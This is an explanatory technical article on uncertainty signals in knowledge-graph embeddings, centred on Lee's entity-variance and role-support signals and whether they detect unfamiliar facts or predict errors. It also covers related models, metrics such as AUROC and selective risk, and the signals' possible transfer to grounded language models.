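# Knowledge-graph uncertainty signals and the detection of unfamiliar facts in language models

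## Knowledge graphs, grounded language models and the question of transfer

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each of which joins a head entity to a tail entity through a named relation, as in (Paris, capital of, France). Search engines and digital assistants use these graphs, which can be very large. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) reported that Google's held 18 billion facts about 570 million entities. The graphs are also missing many facts, so researchers train models on the existing triples to predict the missing ones. Some of these models provide an uncertainty signal, a number that should rise when a query concerns something that rarely appeared in the training data.

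Language models learn from text instead of triples, but they have gaps too, and often answer anyway. In *Unifying Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs*, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model answering that Einstein discovered gravity in 1687. One remedy is to ground the model by supplying it with facts from documents or a knowledge graph before it answers. In *Decomposing Uncertainty in Probabilistic Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Chorok Lee (December 2025) raises the possibility that signals built for graphs could warn a grounded language model that a fact is missing. Lee's signals respond to rare entities and to entities that never appeared with the relation in question during training. Lee tests them only on knowledge graphs and leaves their application to language models for future work.

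### A small graph and how models extend it

Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, use a toy graph about Marie Curie. Six of its triples are enough for most purposes:

| Head | Relation | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | birthPlace | Warsaw |
| Marie Curie | citizenOf | Poland |
| Marie Curie | advised | Marguerite Perey |
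| Marie Curie | discovered | Polonium |
| Marie Curie | wonAward | Nobel Prize in Physics |
| Marie Curie | wonAward | Franklin Medal |

Curie is in all six triples and Perey is in one, so a model trained on this graph would have much more information about Curie.

Link prediction is the task of estimating whether a triple outside the graph is true. Given the query (Marie Curie, discovered, ?), a model tries every entity in the empty slot, scores each resulting triple and ranks them. As *Neural Variational Inference For Estimating Uncertainty in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2019) notes, researchers often simplify the task to this ranking. The scores then don't have to be probabilities, as long as more likely triples score higher.

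Most such models are embeddings: they represent each entity and relation as a list of numbers. In TransE, an early and simple method that *Barack's Wife Hillary* (2019) describes, the head's vector plus the relation's vector should land close to the tail's vector. The model measures the miss as a squared distance:

δ(h, r, t) = ‖v_h + v_r − v_t‖²

Suppose Curie is at (1, 2), polonium is at (4, 2), and the relation "discovered" is the vector (3, 0). Adding the vectors for Curie and "discovered" gives (4, 2), so the squared distance to polonium is 0 and the triple looks highly plausible. The squared distance would be 1 for uranium at (4, 3) and 25 for Warsaw at (0, 5). Real embeddings have many more dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

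Training needs false triples as well as true ones. TransE generates them by replacing the head or tail of a real triple with a random entity, and then minimises max(0, γ + δ(real) − δ(swapped)), where γ is a margin. With γ = 2, the uranium triple gives a loss of 1, so training pushes uranium further away. Warsaw is already far enough away and gives a loss of 0. Because the procedure treats every swapped triple as false, training penalises a true fact if the random draw produces (Marie Curie, wonAward, Nobel Prize in Chemistry).

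### Absent does not mean false

The toy graph contains neither the true triple that Curie won the chemistry prize nor the false one that she discovered uranium, so the graph alone cannot show which is true.

The two standard ways to read such an absence are the closed-world assumption, under which any triple outside the graph is false, and the open-world assumption, under which its truth is unknown. Asked whether Curie was an Australian citizen, a closed-world system answers "no" and an open-world system answers "unknown". The closed-world assumption suits a payroll database, where the employer has every employee on file, but it suits encyclopedic graphs badly. Nickel and colleagues report that Freebase, a large collaborative graph of the time, lacked a place of birth for 71% of the people in it, although its schema made that field mandatory.

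Razniewski and colleagues measure the gap against an ideal graph that contains every true statement in the domain. Recall is the share of the ideal graph's matching triples that the actual graph contains. Curie held Polish, Russian and French citizenship, but the toy graph has only the Polish one, so its recall for her citizenships is one third. The ideal graph is hypothetical, though, and an actual graph normally has no record of where it is incomplete. Gaps arise because sources are incomplete or out of reach, extraction software misses statements, and human editors run out of time.

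*Start from Zero* (2024) sorts triples into four types: known-true, known-false, unknown-true and unknown-false. A fact missing from a graph is an unknown-true triple. An ideal detector would distinguish these from unknown-false triples, which is harder than noticing that a triple is absent.

The same problem affects how researchers evaluate link prediction. The usual test hides some true triples and checks how high the model ranks them against all the unknown triples, which the test counts as false. Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, show that when some of those unknown triples are true, the standard ranking scores grow only logarithmically with the model's strength, so a real improvement can look negligible. The alternative is to collect labels for the unknown triples. *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings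 for Trustworthy Link Prediction* (2020) does this for a selection of predictions, and gives the cost and difficulty of labelling as the reason others rarely do.

### Facts in memory and facts looked up

Even establishing that a language model lacks a fact is hard. A model's parametric knowledge, meaning the facts it can recall without looking anything up, is stored only implicitly in its weights, so nobody can search the weights for a triple.

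Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested models' behaviour on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, and counted the fact as stored if the model could usually supply the answer. They also asked four questions about the fact without the article, two of them in the reverse direction, and counted it as recalled only if the model got all four right more often than not. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them unless they could reason before answering. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the fact is missing from memory. Training pipelines probably favour Wikipedia, though, so the storage figures could be much lower for private records or recent events.

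Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection when a question arrives and adds what it finds to the model's input, as *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) explains. According to *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), knowledge stored in a model's weights is expensive to update and difficult to trace to its source. Retrieval addresses both weaknesses. The collection can be a set of documents or a knowledge graph. In 2019, *Barack's Wife Hillary* introduced a language model that selected facts from a knowledge graph and copied them into the text it was generating.

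Retrieval can also leave a language model without a fact that the graph contains. The toy graph includes the Franklin Medal triple, but a search that returned only Curie's birthplace and citizenship would miss it. A better search could recover that triple, but not the chemistry prize, which is absent from the graph.

Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, counted a similar pair of failures in documents. Their main benchmark, MuSiQue, has questions that take several steps, each with a passage marked as its source. Over 6,401 steps, the search missed the marked passage 30.7% of the time. In another 27.3%, the search found the passage, but a language model acting as judge decided that the retrieved text did not answer the step's question. The second figure is less reliable, because the judge was mostly too strict where it disagreed with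 human annotators, and a narrower step-by-step count gives 598 such failures, or about 9%. Both kinds of failure still occur, and a system that searches again when the text lacks the fact will often fail to find it.

Grounded models can also use closed-world reasoning. In an example from *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), the retrieved text covered the year 2018 but did not mention fundraising, and the model concluded that no fundraising had taken place. It should have responded that it could not answer.

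### Measuring a detector

Five invented answers about Curie show how the usual measures work and why they can disagree.

| Question | System's answer | Confidence | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Curie born? | Warsaw | 0.9 | yes |
| Did Curie win the Nobel Prize in Physics? | Yes | 0.8 | yes |
| Did Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry? | No | 0.7 | no |
| Did Curie advise Marguerite Perey? | Yes | 0.6 | yes |
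| Did Curie discover uranium? | Yes | 0.5 | no |

The chemistry answer is a confident error: wrong, with a high score attached.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Here the positive cases are the right answers and the score is confidence. Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to get higher confidence than right ones. A detector based only on how familiar Curie is would give all five questions the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

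Lee treats unfamiliar triples as the positive cases, so the AUROC is the chance that an unfamiliar triple gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. It can be high even if the unfamiliar triples are not the ones the model gets wrong.

AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. Halving every confidence in the table would leave it at 0.83 but would change calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The five answers have an average confidence of 0.70 and 60% of them are right, so the system is overconfident by ten percentage points. After halving, the average would be 0.35 and the system would be underconfident by 25 points.

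The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. Here it is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.49 + 0.16 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.19. The chemistry answer contributes more than half of the total because squaring gives the most weight to confident errors. Halving the confidences would raise the score to 0.27.

A system can also abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold. The answer rate is the share of questions it still answers, and the selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold can lower both, so the selective risk is hard to interpret without the answer rate. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) sets out this trade-off for image classifiers and other neural networks, and *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) applies the same two measures to scientific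 questions that come with evidence. With no threshold, the Curie system answers every question and has a selective risk of 40%. A threshold of 0.55 lowers the answer rate to 80% and the risk to 25%. Removing the chemistry error takes a threshold above 0.7, which lowers the answer rate to 40%.

Many papers call the answer rate "coverage", but the word has several other uses in this literature. Lee uses it for whether an entity occurred with a relation in training. This is a yes-or-no version of role support, which measures how often the entity was the head or tail of that relation. *Conformal Path Reasoning* (2026) presents a method that answers questions from a knowledge graph with a set of candidates, and uses "coverage" for the share of sets that include a true answer. At one setting on the benchmark WebQSP, 76.8% of the method's sets included a true answer, and the average set had 17.77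 candidates. The figures for an earlier method were 72.3% and 98.81 candidates. A system can raise this share just by returning larger sets, and it never has to abstain. Razniewski and colleagues note that some authors also use "coverage" for the completeness of a graph.

### What it would mean for the signals to transfer

In the strictest sense, transfer means that the same numerical score works in a language model. Lee computes uncertainty from the variance of each entity's embedding and from a table of the entities and relations that occurred together in the training triples. An ordinary language model has no such variance for each entity, and its training text does not come as triples. Outside researchers also cannot inspect the training text of the leading commercial models. If a system retrieves from a knowledge graph, someone could build the table from that graph. But the score would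 describe the graph, and the language model might have memorized a fact regardless of its score.

A looser claim is that the same kind of evidence is informative even if researchers have to measure it differently. Entity familiarity, meaning how well a model knows an entity whatever the question, might show up in how often the name occurs in the training text or in the model's internal activity. Role support might show up in how often the entity occurs together with the relation. There is some reason to expect this. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models recalled obscure facts less often than popular ones, with a gap that often exceeded 25 percentage points, although the gap in what the models had stored was only a few points. Rarity therefore seems to be more informative about whether a language model can recall a fact than about whether it has stored it.

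In practice, the most important reading is that the signal brings the same benefit, fewer errors when a system acts on it. Finding missing facts does not guarantee this. A detector might flag the chemistry question because the graph lacks the triple, but if the language model would have answered correctly from memory, abstaining loses a right answer and prevents no error. If the detector also flags the uranium question, it prevents an error although no true fact was missing. Abstaining at random would also reduce errors, because the system would answer fewer questions, but on average it would leave the selective risk unchanged. A fair test therefore holds the answer rate fixed and checks whether the new signal gives a lower selective risk than the system's existing confidence score.

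## How knowledge-graph models signal an unfamiliar fact

*Thesis Proposal* (Zhu, 2025) finds that researchers have done little work on uncertainty in knowledge-graph embeddings, but several kinds of model produce a number that could serve as a warning that a fact is unfamiliar. Some of these numbers rise when a triple looks false, some when a question has many answers, and others when the training data contains little about an entity.

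Lee's own signals and the detection results below come from version 2 of the paper. Lee heavily revised the paper in 2026 and retitled it *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking*. The revision corrects several claims, and Lee has not yet reproduced the detection results.

### Plausibility and learned confidence

The plausibility score can itself serve as the signal. A low score, like Warsaw's in the earlier TransE example, means that the triple fits the patterns in the training graph poorly. This could be either because the triple is false or because one of its entities appeared too rarely for training to move its vector to a suitable place.

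Some graphs attach a confidence score to every triple. *Embedding Uncertain Knowledge Graphs* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduces a model for these graphs called UKGE. In the paper's examples, (college, synonym, university) has a confidence of 0.99 and (fork, atlocation, kitchen) has 0.4. UKGE represents the head, relation and tail of a triple as vectors, multiplies them dimension by dimension and adds up the products. For example, if the head is (1, 2), the relation is (1, 0.5) and the tail is (2, 1), the sum is 3, which a standard logistic curve turns into a confidence of 0.95. Training minimises the squared difference between this prediction and the recorded score.

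Triples outside the graph have no recorded score, and UKGE uses soft logic to avoid treating them all as false. If "college" and "university" are synonyms with confidence 0.99, and "university" and "institute" with 0.86, a rule that synonyms are transitive implies that "college" and "institute" are synonyms with confidence of at least 0.99 + 0.86 − 1 = 0.85. Training penalises any prediction below that. A separate rule pushes every unseen triple towards a low score, so UKGE still treats a missing triple as false where no other rule applies.

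UKGE's uncertainty is about the fact or the process that recorded it. In ConceptNet, a graph of commonsense knowledge, the confidence scores come mainly from how often crowd workers gave the same answer. In a graph of protein interactions, they are the probabilities that two proteins interact. A prediction of 0.5 could therefore be an accurate estimate for two well-studied proteins rather than a sign that the model lacks information about them.

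Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *Certainty in Uncertainty* that UKGE and its successors give a single number without indicating how far off it might be. In their example, a predicted score of 0.3 for a harmful drug interaction suggests a low risk, unless the plausible range runs from 0.2 to 0.95. Their method, UnKGCP, adds such a range. It measures the model's errors on held-out triples, divides each error by the entropy of the prediction, and uses a high quantile of the results to set the width of intervals for new predictions. Entropy is highest when the prediction is 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1.

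On average, the intervals contain the recorded score at least as often as the user specifies, provided that new triples come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Triples about new entities would probably break that condition. An interval's width depends only on the predicted score, so two drug pairs that both score 0.3 get the same interval, even if one pair's drugs appear in thousands of training triples and the other's in two.

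### Gaussian spread and boxes

KG2E replaces each entity's point with a Gaussian distribution, whose mean gives the entity's position and whose variance gives its spread in each dimension. It learns from ordinary triples without confidence scores. According to *KG2E*, a documentation page for the open-source library PyKEEN, the variance is meant to model uncertainty about an entity, which can depend on how many observed triples include it. Curie, with six triples in the toy graph, should therefore have a smaller variance than Perey, with one.

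An entity's variance in KG2E is the closest of these signals to entity familiarity, but it measures familiarity only indirectly. PyKEEN's default settings keep the variance between 0.05 and 5, so differences in training data that would push it past those limits have no effect. KG2E also gives relations their own variances, but Curie's variance is the same whether the question is about her awards or her citizenship.

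*Probabilistic Entity Representation Model for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Choudhary, Rao and colleagues, 2021) uses Gaussians for a different purpose. Its model, PERM, answers logical queries, and the spread of a Gaussian represents how broad the query is. "Canadians" has more answers than "Canadian Turing Award winners", so its Gaussian has a wider spread.

To follow a relation from an entity, PERM adds their means and combines their variances as 1 / (1/σ²_entity + 1/σ²_relation). The result depends on the relation as well as the entity. In one dimension, with an entity variance of 4, a relation variance of 4 gives a combined variance of 2, while a relation variance of 0.5 gives 0.44. The combined variance can also be large for a thoroughly documented entity because the question has many answers. When PERM ranks candidate answers, it ignores each candidate's own variance, so the ranking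 doesn't signal that a candidate is rarely seen.

Version 2 of Lee's paper credited PERM to the wrong authors and described it as a Gaussian-process method called GP-KGE. PERM gives each entity a Gaussian distribution, whereas a Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions. The revision restores the correct authors and description.

*Probabilistic Box Embeddings for Uncertain Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Chen, Boratko and colleagues, 2021) presents BEUrRE, a model that represents entities as boxes and, like UKGE, learns from confidence-scored triples. The volume of a box acts as a probability, so the box for a broad concept such as "mammal" should be larger than the box for "cat" and contain it. Each relation moves and rescales the head and tail boxes using a separate transformation for each. The predicted confidence is the volume that the two transformed boxes share,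 divided by the volume of the tail's box.

In one dimension, suppose a relation places the head at [0, 4] and the tail at [3, 5]. They overlap by a length of 1 and the tail has a length of 2, so the confidence is 0.5. If another relation places the head at [1, 5] and leaves the tail where it was, the confidence is 1. Version 2 of Lee's paper said that BEUrRE doesn't use the relation, an error the revision corrects. BEUrRE still doesn't measure how little data there is about an entity. A large box represents a broad concept, and the parameter that controls how fuzzy the edges are has the same value for every box.

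### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to train the same kind of model several times and compare the results. Each run starts from different random vectors, processes the triples in a different order and generates different false ones. Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Multiplicity of Knowledge Graph Embeddings in Link Prediction*, tested six embedding methods and kept only the runs with nearly equal overall accuracy. These runs conflicted on 8% to 39% of the test queries, meaning that one run ranked an answer among its top candidates and another did not.

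When training runs disagree on a prediction, the graph and the training method do not determine the answer, so it depends on chance. Checking for disagreement requires several training runs but no confidence labels. Agreement is less informative because every run learns from the same graph and can make the same mistake. In the best case, voting among the runs removed 66% to 78% of the conflicts. Voting makes the answers more stable but adds no facts, and a system that passes on only the winning answer loses the warning that the runs disagreed.

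| Signal | Learns from | What a high value of uncertainty refers to | Depends on the relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low plausibility | True triples and random swaps | Poor fit with learned patterns | Yes |
| Learned confidence (UKGE) | Triples with confidence scores | A doubtful fact, or one that holds only sometimes | Yes |
| Entity variance (KG2E) | True triples and random swaps | Little information about an entity | No |
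| Query spread (PERM) | Queries and their answers | Many possible answers | Yes |
| Box overlap (BEUrRE) | Triples with confidence scores | Two concepts that overlap little in this relation | Yes |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several training runs | A prediction that depends on chance in training | Yes |

### Lee's two signals

Entity variance is the only signal in the table that ignores the relation, and Lee builds on it. The entity signal, which Lee calls semantic uncertainty, is the average variance of the head and the tail across the d dimensions of their vectors:

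U_sem(h, r, t) = (1/2d) Σ_j (σ²_h,j + σ²_t,j)

The relation r appears on the left but not on the right. Lee therefore adds a structural signal based on a table of training co-occurrences. The entry c(e, r) is 1 if entity e appeared in any training triple with relation r, and 0 otherwise. The signal counts the missing entries:

U_str(h, r, t) = 2 − c(h, r) − c(t, r)

The score can be 0, 1 or 2. In the toy graph, (Marguerite Perey, birthPlace, Polonium) scores 2 because neither entity appears with birthPlace. (Marie Curie, birthPlace, Poland) scores 1 because Curie appears with birthPlace but Poland appears only with citizenOf. This triple is reasonable despite its score, since Curie was born in Warsaw, which is in Poland. The false triple (Marguerite Perey, advised, Marie Curie) scores 0 because both women appear with advised and version 2 does not distinguish heads from tails. The revision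 keeps the two roles separate.

Scoring each triple requires two lookups in the table, which Lee found adds less than 2% to the model's scoring time. A full table for a graph the size of Wikidata, with 90 million entities and 1,000 relations, would take 360 GB, so Lee suggests storing only the entity-relation pairs that occurred. Lee also trained a network to predict a separate variance for each entity in each relation, but found only marginal benefits over looking up the pairs.

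The combined signal is a weighted sum, αU_sem + (1 − α)U_str, with α between 0 and 1. It is meant to cover two cases. An emerging entity is rare in the training data, so its variance should be high. A novel context pairs a well-known entity with a relation it never appeared in during training, so U_str is above zero even though the variance may be low.

### Why entity frequency misses novel contexts

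Version 2 includes a theorem about novel contexts, which rests on two main assumptions. The detector's score must depend only on how often the head and the tail appeared in training. Entity variance meets this condition if equally frequent entities always have equal variances. The novel contexts must also have the same mix of head and tail frequencies as the familiar triples. The detector's AUROC is then exactly 0.5:

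1. Pick one novel triple and one familiar triple at random, independently of each other.
2. Their frequencies follow the same distribution. The score depends on nothing else, so their scores follow the same distribution too.
3. Let p be the chance that the novel triple has the higher score. By symmetry, the chance that the familiar triple has the higher score is also p, which leaves 1 − 2p for a tie.
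4. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is p + (1 − 2p)/2 = 1/2.

Suppose half the triples in each group score 0.2 and the other half score 0.6. The novel triple scores higher in a quarter of the pairs, the familiar triple scores higher in a quarter, and the two tie in half. Counting each tie as half gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

Real groups rarely match exactly, but the result weakens gradually as they diverge. Let d be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the two groups' shares in any set of frequencies. Each group then has a common part of size 1 − d. If we draw one triple from each group, both come from the common part with probability (1 − d)², and those pairs contribute an average of one half to the AUROC. Even if every other pair is ranked in the same direction, the AUROC cannot differ from 0.5 by more than d − d²/2. With d = 0.1, it lies between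 0.405 and 0.595. This bound comes from Lee's revision, which tightens an earlier one.

The theorem limits only scores that depend on entity frequency. The same model's plausibility score can still change with the relation, and so can the signals from UKGE, BEUrRE and an ensemble.

Version 2 of Lee's paper argued that the frequencies of novel and familiar triples matched in practice by reporting how often a novel triple had a familiar one with nearly the same frequencies. The revision rejects that argument with a counterexample. If 99% of novel triples and 1% of familiar ones have a score of 1, and the rest have a score of 0, every novel triple has a familiar match, but the score still separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.99. The groups need similar proportions of triples at each frequency, which the existence of a match does not establish.

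### What the detectors found on FB15k-237

The main benchmark was FB15k-237, an extract from Freebase with 14,541 entities, 237 relations and 272,115 training triples. Lee called a test triple "emerging" if either entity's training frequency fell below the 10th percentile, and a "novel context" if both entities were above that threshold but at least one had never appeared with the relation. Lee compared each kind of unfamiliar triple with the remaining 13,050 triples, which formed the familiar group.

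| Unfamiliar triples | Number | AUROC of the entity signal | AUROC of the structural signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging entities | 2,223 | 0.826 | 0.784 |
| Novel contexts | 5,193 | 0.421 | 1.000 |
| Both | 7,416 | 0.542 | 0.935 |

The bottom row follows from the other two. Both kinds of unfamiliar triple face the same familiar group, so the overall AUROC is an average weighted by their numbers:

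- Entity signal: (2,223 × 0.826 + 5,193 × 0.421) / 7,416 = 0.542
- Structural signal: (2,223 × 0.784 + 5,193 × 1.000) / 7,416 = 0.935

Novel contexts make up 70% of the unfamiliar triples, so they largely determine the overall AUROC. If the two numbers were exchanged, the overall AUROC would be 0.705 for the entity signal and 0.849 for the structural signal, and the gap would shrink from 0.39 to 0.14.

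On YAGO3-10, a graph with 123,161 entities, the order was reversed, with an AUROC of 0.824 for the entity signal and 0.760 for the structural signal. Under Lee's definitions, the structural signal must score 1.000 on novel contexts and at least 0.5 on emerging entities, so novel contexts made up at most 52% of the unfamiliar triples there. A comparison of overall AUROCs therefore depends heavily on the mix of novel contexts and emerging entities in the test.

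Version 2 also gives a second, incompatible count for FB15k-237, with 1,317 emerging triples and 5,678 novel ones. The published overall AUROCs fit the first count, since the second would give 0.497 and 0.959. The revision reports the conflict but doesn't resolve it.

The entity signal's AUROC of 0.421 on novel contexts is worse than chance, so it tended to rank novel contexts as more familiar than the familiar triples. If frequency alone determined the score, the bound above would require a distance of at least 0.08 between the groups. Lee's explanation of the figure conflicts with the frequencies in the same paper. Entities in novel contexts had a mean training frequency of 35.1, compared with 44.7 for familiar triples. Rarer entities should have higher variance, which would push the AUROC above 0.5.

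The conflict has at least two possible explanations. A few extremely common entities could raise the mean for familiar triples without affecting most of the pairs that AUROC compares. Or the variance may not follow frequency closely, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. It is also unclear what the signal measured, because version 2 labels it "frequency" in the main results, and Lee now cautions that frequency and learned variance are not interchangeable.

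### Combining the signals

On FB15k-237, a fixed average of the two signals had an AUROC of 0.951, and a mixture with a learned weight, which Lee called CAGP, had 0.986. On YAGO3-10, the figures were 0.892 and 0.942. In each case, the combination did better than either signal alone.

A second theorem in version 2 was meant to explain this improvement, but whether combining the signals helps depends on α, the weight on the entity score. The revision gives an example in which familiar triples have an entity score of 0.6 and a structural score of 0, emerging triples have 1 and 0, and novel contexts have 0 and 1, with equal numbers of each. The structural score alone has an AUROC of 0.75. With α = 0.5, familiar triples score 0.3 and all the unfamiliar ones score 0.5, so the AUROC is 1. With α = 0.9, novel contexts score 0.1, below the 0.54 for familiar triples, and the AUROC falls to 0.5.

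Lee's revised theorem guarantees perfect separation for a small enough α only if every emerging triple has a higher entity score than every familiar one. On FB15k-237, this was true for about 83% of pairs, so the gain there is an empirical result. Another graph might need a different weight.

### Random corruptions are an easier test

Many papers instead test detectors on random corruptions, the same kind of swapped triples that embedding models usually train on. Unsurprisingly, plausibility scores detect these very well, with an AUROC of about 0.99 in version 2 of Lee's paper. A random replacement also tends to be obviously wrong, as in (Marie Curie, discovered, Franklin Medal).

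The emerging, novel and familiar groups together make up the 20,466 triples of the published test set. They contain no corruptions, because Freebase recorded every triple as a fact. A detector that flags a novel context here is flagging a recorded fact, and there is no obvious reason to expect plausibility scores to mark it as suspect. A high AUROC on random corruptions therefore shows that a model can reject unlikely combinations, but it is poor evidence that the model can recognise a true fact of a kind it has not seen.

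### Why the perfect score is circular

The structural signal's AUROC of 1.000 on novel contexts follows from the definitions. Lee labels a triple with two common entities as novel if c(h, r) or c(t, r) is 0, and as familiar if both are 1. The detector uses the same two entries, so every novel context must score 1 or 2 and every familiar triple must score 0. The AUROC would therefore be 1.000 without training a model, even on a graph of invented facts.

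The objection also applies to the combined score. Suppose a rule flags a triple if either entity is below the frequency threshold or either table entry is missing. That rule reproduces all of Lee's labels and would have an overall AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.986 for the learned mixture. Lee now acknowledges that reconstructing the labels can check that the software works but cannot show that the signal predicts a model's failures.

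The results on emerging entities are less circular. Their labels depend on frequency alone, so the structural signal does not get them right automatically. It scores each emerging triple either the same as the familiar triples or higher, and if a share ρ of the emerging triples tie, its AUROC is 1 − ρ/2. The reported 0.784 implies that about 43% of the emerging triples had both table entries and the other 57% lacked at least one. Rare entities have few chances to appear with any given relation, so the two signals overlap. Version 2's proof counted ties as zero instead of one half, so it gave 0.59 instead of 0.795 for a case in which 41% of triples tie.

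The entity signal's score of 0.826 is also partly circular. Frequency defines the label, so the score mostly measures how well the variance follows frequency, as it is supposed to. Averaging the head and the tail may explain some of the shortfall, because a common entity can hide a rare one.

Version 2 also called these splits "temporal", as if the unfamiliar triples had entered the graph after training. Lee simulated this by sorting an existing test set by frequency and table entries. A chronological test would train on facts up to a certain date and test on all later facts, including new facts about familiar entities in familiar relations. Version 2 mentions a result on ICEWS14, a dataset of dated political events, but the main results it points to do not include any on that dataset.

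A missing table entry is also weak evidence that a triple is false. The revision grouped the test triples of WN18RR, a graph of relations between English words, into 2,689 questions that ask for a tail. For 28% of them, compared with 7% for FB15k-237, none of the recorded answers had been the tail of that relation in training. A system that rejected every such answer could not have answered those questions correctly. Version 2 claimed that abstaining on uncertain triples reduced errors by 43%, but Lee now disputes that figure.

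## Whether those signals predict errors in knowledge graphs

Lee tested only whether the signals could detect which recorded facts were unfamiliar. Predicting errors is a different task, in which a model answers a question such as (Marie Curie, birthPlace, ?) and the signal should be higher if the answer is wrong. If the training data contains no birthplace for Curie, the question is a novel context, but it may be easy because other triples link her closely to Warsaw. A question about her awards looks familiar because the training data contains two of them, but the model may still fail to name the third.

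A signal's measured performance also depends on which tail it scores. A working system has only its own prediction, while a researcher also has the recorded answer. In Lee's example, two questions about the same relation have recorded answers a and b. The model answers a to both, so it gets the second one wrong. In the training data, a appears as a tail of this relation and b does not. A signal computed from the recorded answers flags only the second question and has an AUROC of 1. A signal computed from the predictions gives both questions the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. Scoring the recorded answer can therefore leak it, even when the counts come entirely from training data.

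### The design of the 2026 revision

Lee's revision computes the signals at the predicted tail, using FB15k-237, WN18RR and CoDEx-S, a smaller graph drawn from Wikidata. Lee trained fifteen predictors from scratch with two embedding methods, DistMult and ComplEx. DistMult always gives (A, advised, B) the same score as (B, advised, A), while ComplEx uses complex numbers, which let the scores differ. Lee then trained the nine ComplEx models further and built six ensembles of three models each. These totals include three random seeds for every configuration, so they overstate the number of independent tests.

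The basic training compared each real triple with 16 random corruptions over 30 passes through the data. The further training ran for up to eight more passes, also included every triple in reverse, and made the model pick the right entity from all those in the graph.

Each test question asks for a tail. The model can choose any entity from the training data except those the training data already lists as answers to that question. Its choice counts as an error if the test set does not record it as an answer, even if it is true. The experiments therefore measure whether a model recovers recorded facts.

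The missing-support score is version 2's structural signal rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with the head and tail roles kept separate. Lee had already examined FB15k-237 and WN18RR when forming the hypotheses, but fixed the main comparisons for CoDEx-S before downloading its triples.

### Stronger training reverses the signal

In the following table, the positive cases for AUROC are the wrong answers, and the figures are averages over three ComplEx models.

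| Graph | Questions | Accuracy, basic training | Accuracy, further training | AUROC, basic training | AUROC, further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 10,301 | 10.1% | 44.4% | 0.689 | 0.364 |
| CoDEx-S | 1,105 | 14.4% | 45.6% | 0.729 | 0.430 |
| WN18RR | 2,689 | 37.5% | 45.0% | 0.768 | 0.634 |

With the weaker models, missing support predicted errors moderately well on all three graphs. After further training, missing support tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones on FB15k-237 and CoDEx-S, with every seed.

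The practical effect on FB15k-237 is large. The stronger models were wrong on 55.7% of the questions. If they answered the questions with the lowest missing-support scores first, their selective risk, averaged over all answer rates, was 65.6%, which is higher than abstaining at random would have given. Ranking the questions by the gap between the model's two best plausibility scores gave an average risk of 28.9%.

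Lee changed the training objective, optimiser, use of reversed triples and amount of training all at once, so the experiment can't isolate which change caused the reversal. It still shows that a fixed penalty for missing support can stop working when the model improves.

### Head support and tail support behave differently

The score treats a missing head role and a missing tail role as equally bad. The error rates after further training show why this fails:

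| Head seen in this role? | Predicted tail seen in this role? | Error rate, FB15k-237 | Error rate, WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 70.8% | 28.9% |
| Yes | No | 98.8% | 36.6% |
| No | Yes | 29.1% | 71.4% |
| No | No | 84.2% | 61.2% |

The two middle rows get the same score of 0.5, but on FB15k-237 their error rates are 98.8% and 29.1%. An unsupported tail is a strong sign of error on that dataset. However, further training reduced the share of predictions with an unsupported tail from 55.5% to 8.5%, so the head then determined most of the ranking. In one of the three runs, the head lacked support for 66% of the right answers and only 28% of the wrong ones.

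The rules of the test may explain this. If a head has support, the training data already contains at least one answer to the question, and the model is not allowed to repeat it, so a question about Curie's awards then asks for another award. A person normally has only one birthplace, so a test question about it usually has a head without support. Missing head support may therefore mark questions with a single answer, which could be easier. But Lee's experiments do not isolate a cause, and this explanation cannot hold everywhere, because missing head support is associated with more errors on WN18RR.

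### Averaging over relations changes the conclusion

AUROC compares every wrong answer with every right one, and most of those pairs concern different relations. Lee separates the two kinds of pair. If w is the share of pairs that concern the same relation, then

AUROC = w × AUROC(same relation) + (1 − w) × AUROC(different relations)

For the stronger models on FB15k-237, w is only 1.72%, and the calculation is 0.0172 × 0.455 + 0.9828 × 0.362 = 0.364. The signal is below chance even within relations, so differences in difficulty between relations do not fully explain the reversal.

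The within-relation AUROC depends on how much weight each relation has. A relation with 400 wrong and 400 right answers contributes 160,000 pairs, while one with four of each contributes 16. Questions about people's professions alone provide over 40% of the same-relation pairs on FB15k-237. If every relation counts equally, the AUROC rises from 0.455 to 0.551 on FB15k-237 and from 0.483 to 0.565 on CoDEx-S. In one FB15k-237 run, the signal was better than chance in 74 relations, worse in 34 and at chance in 29.

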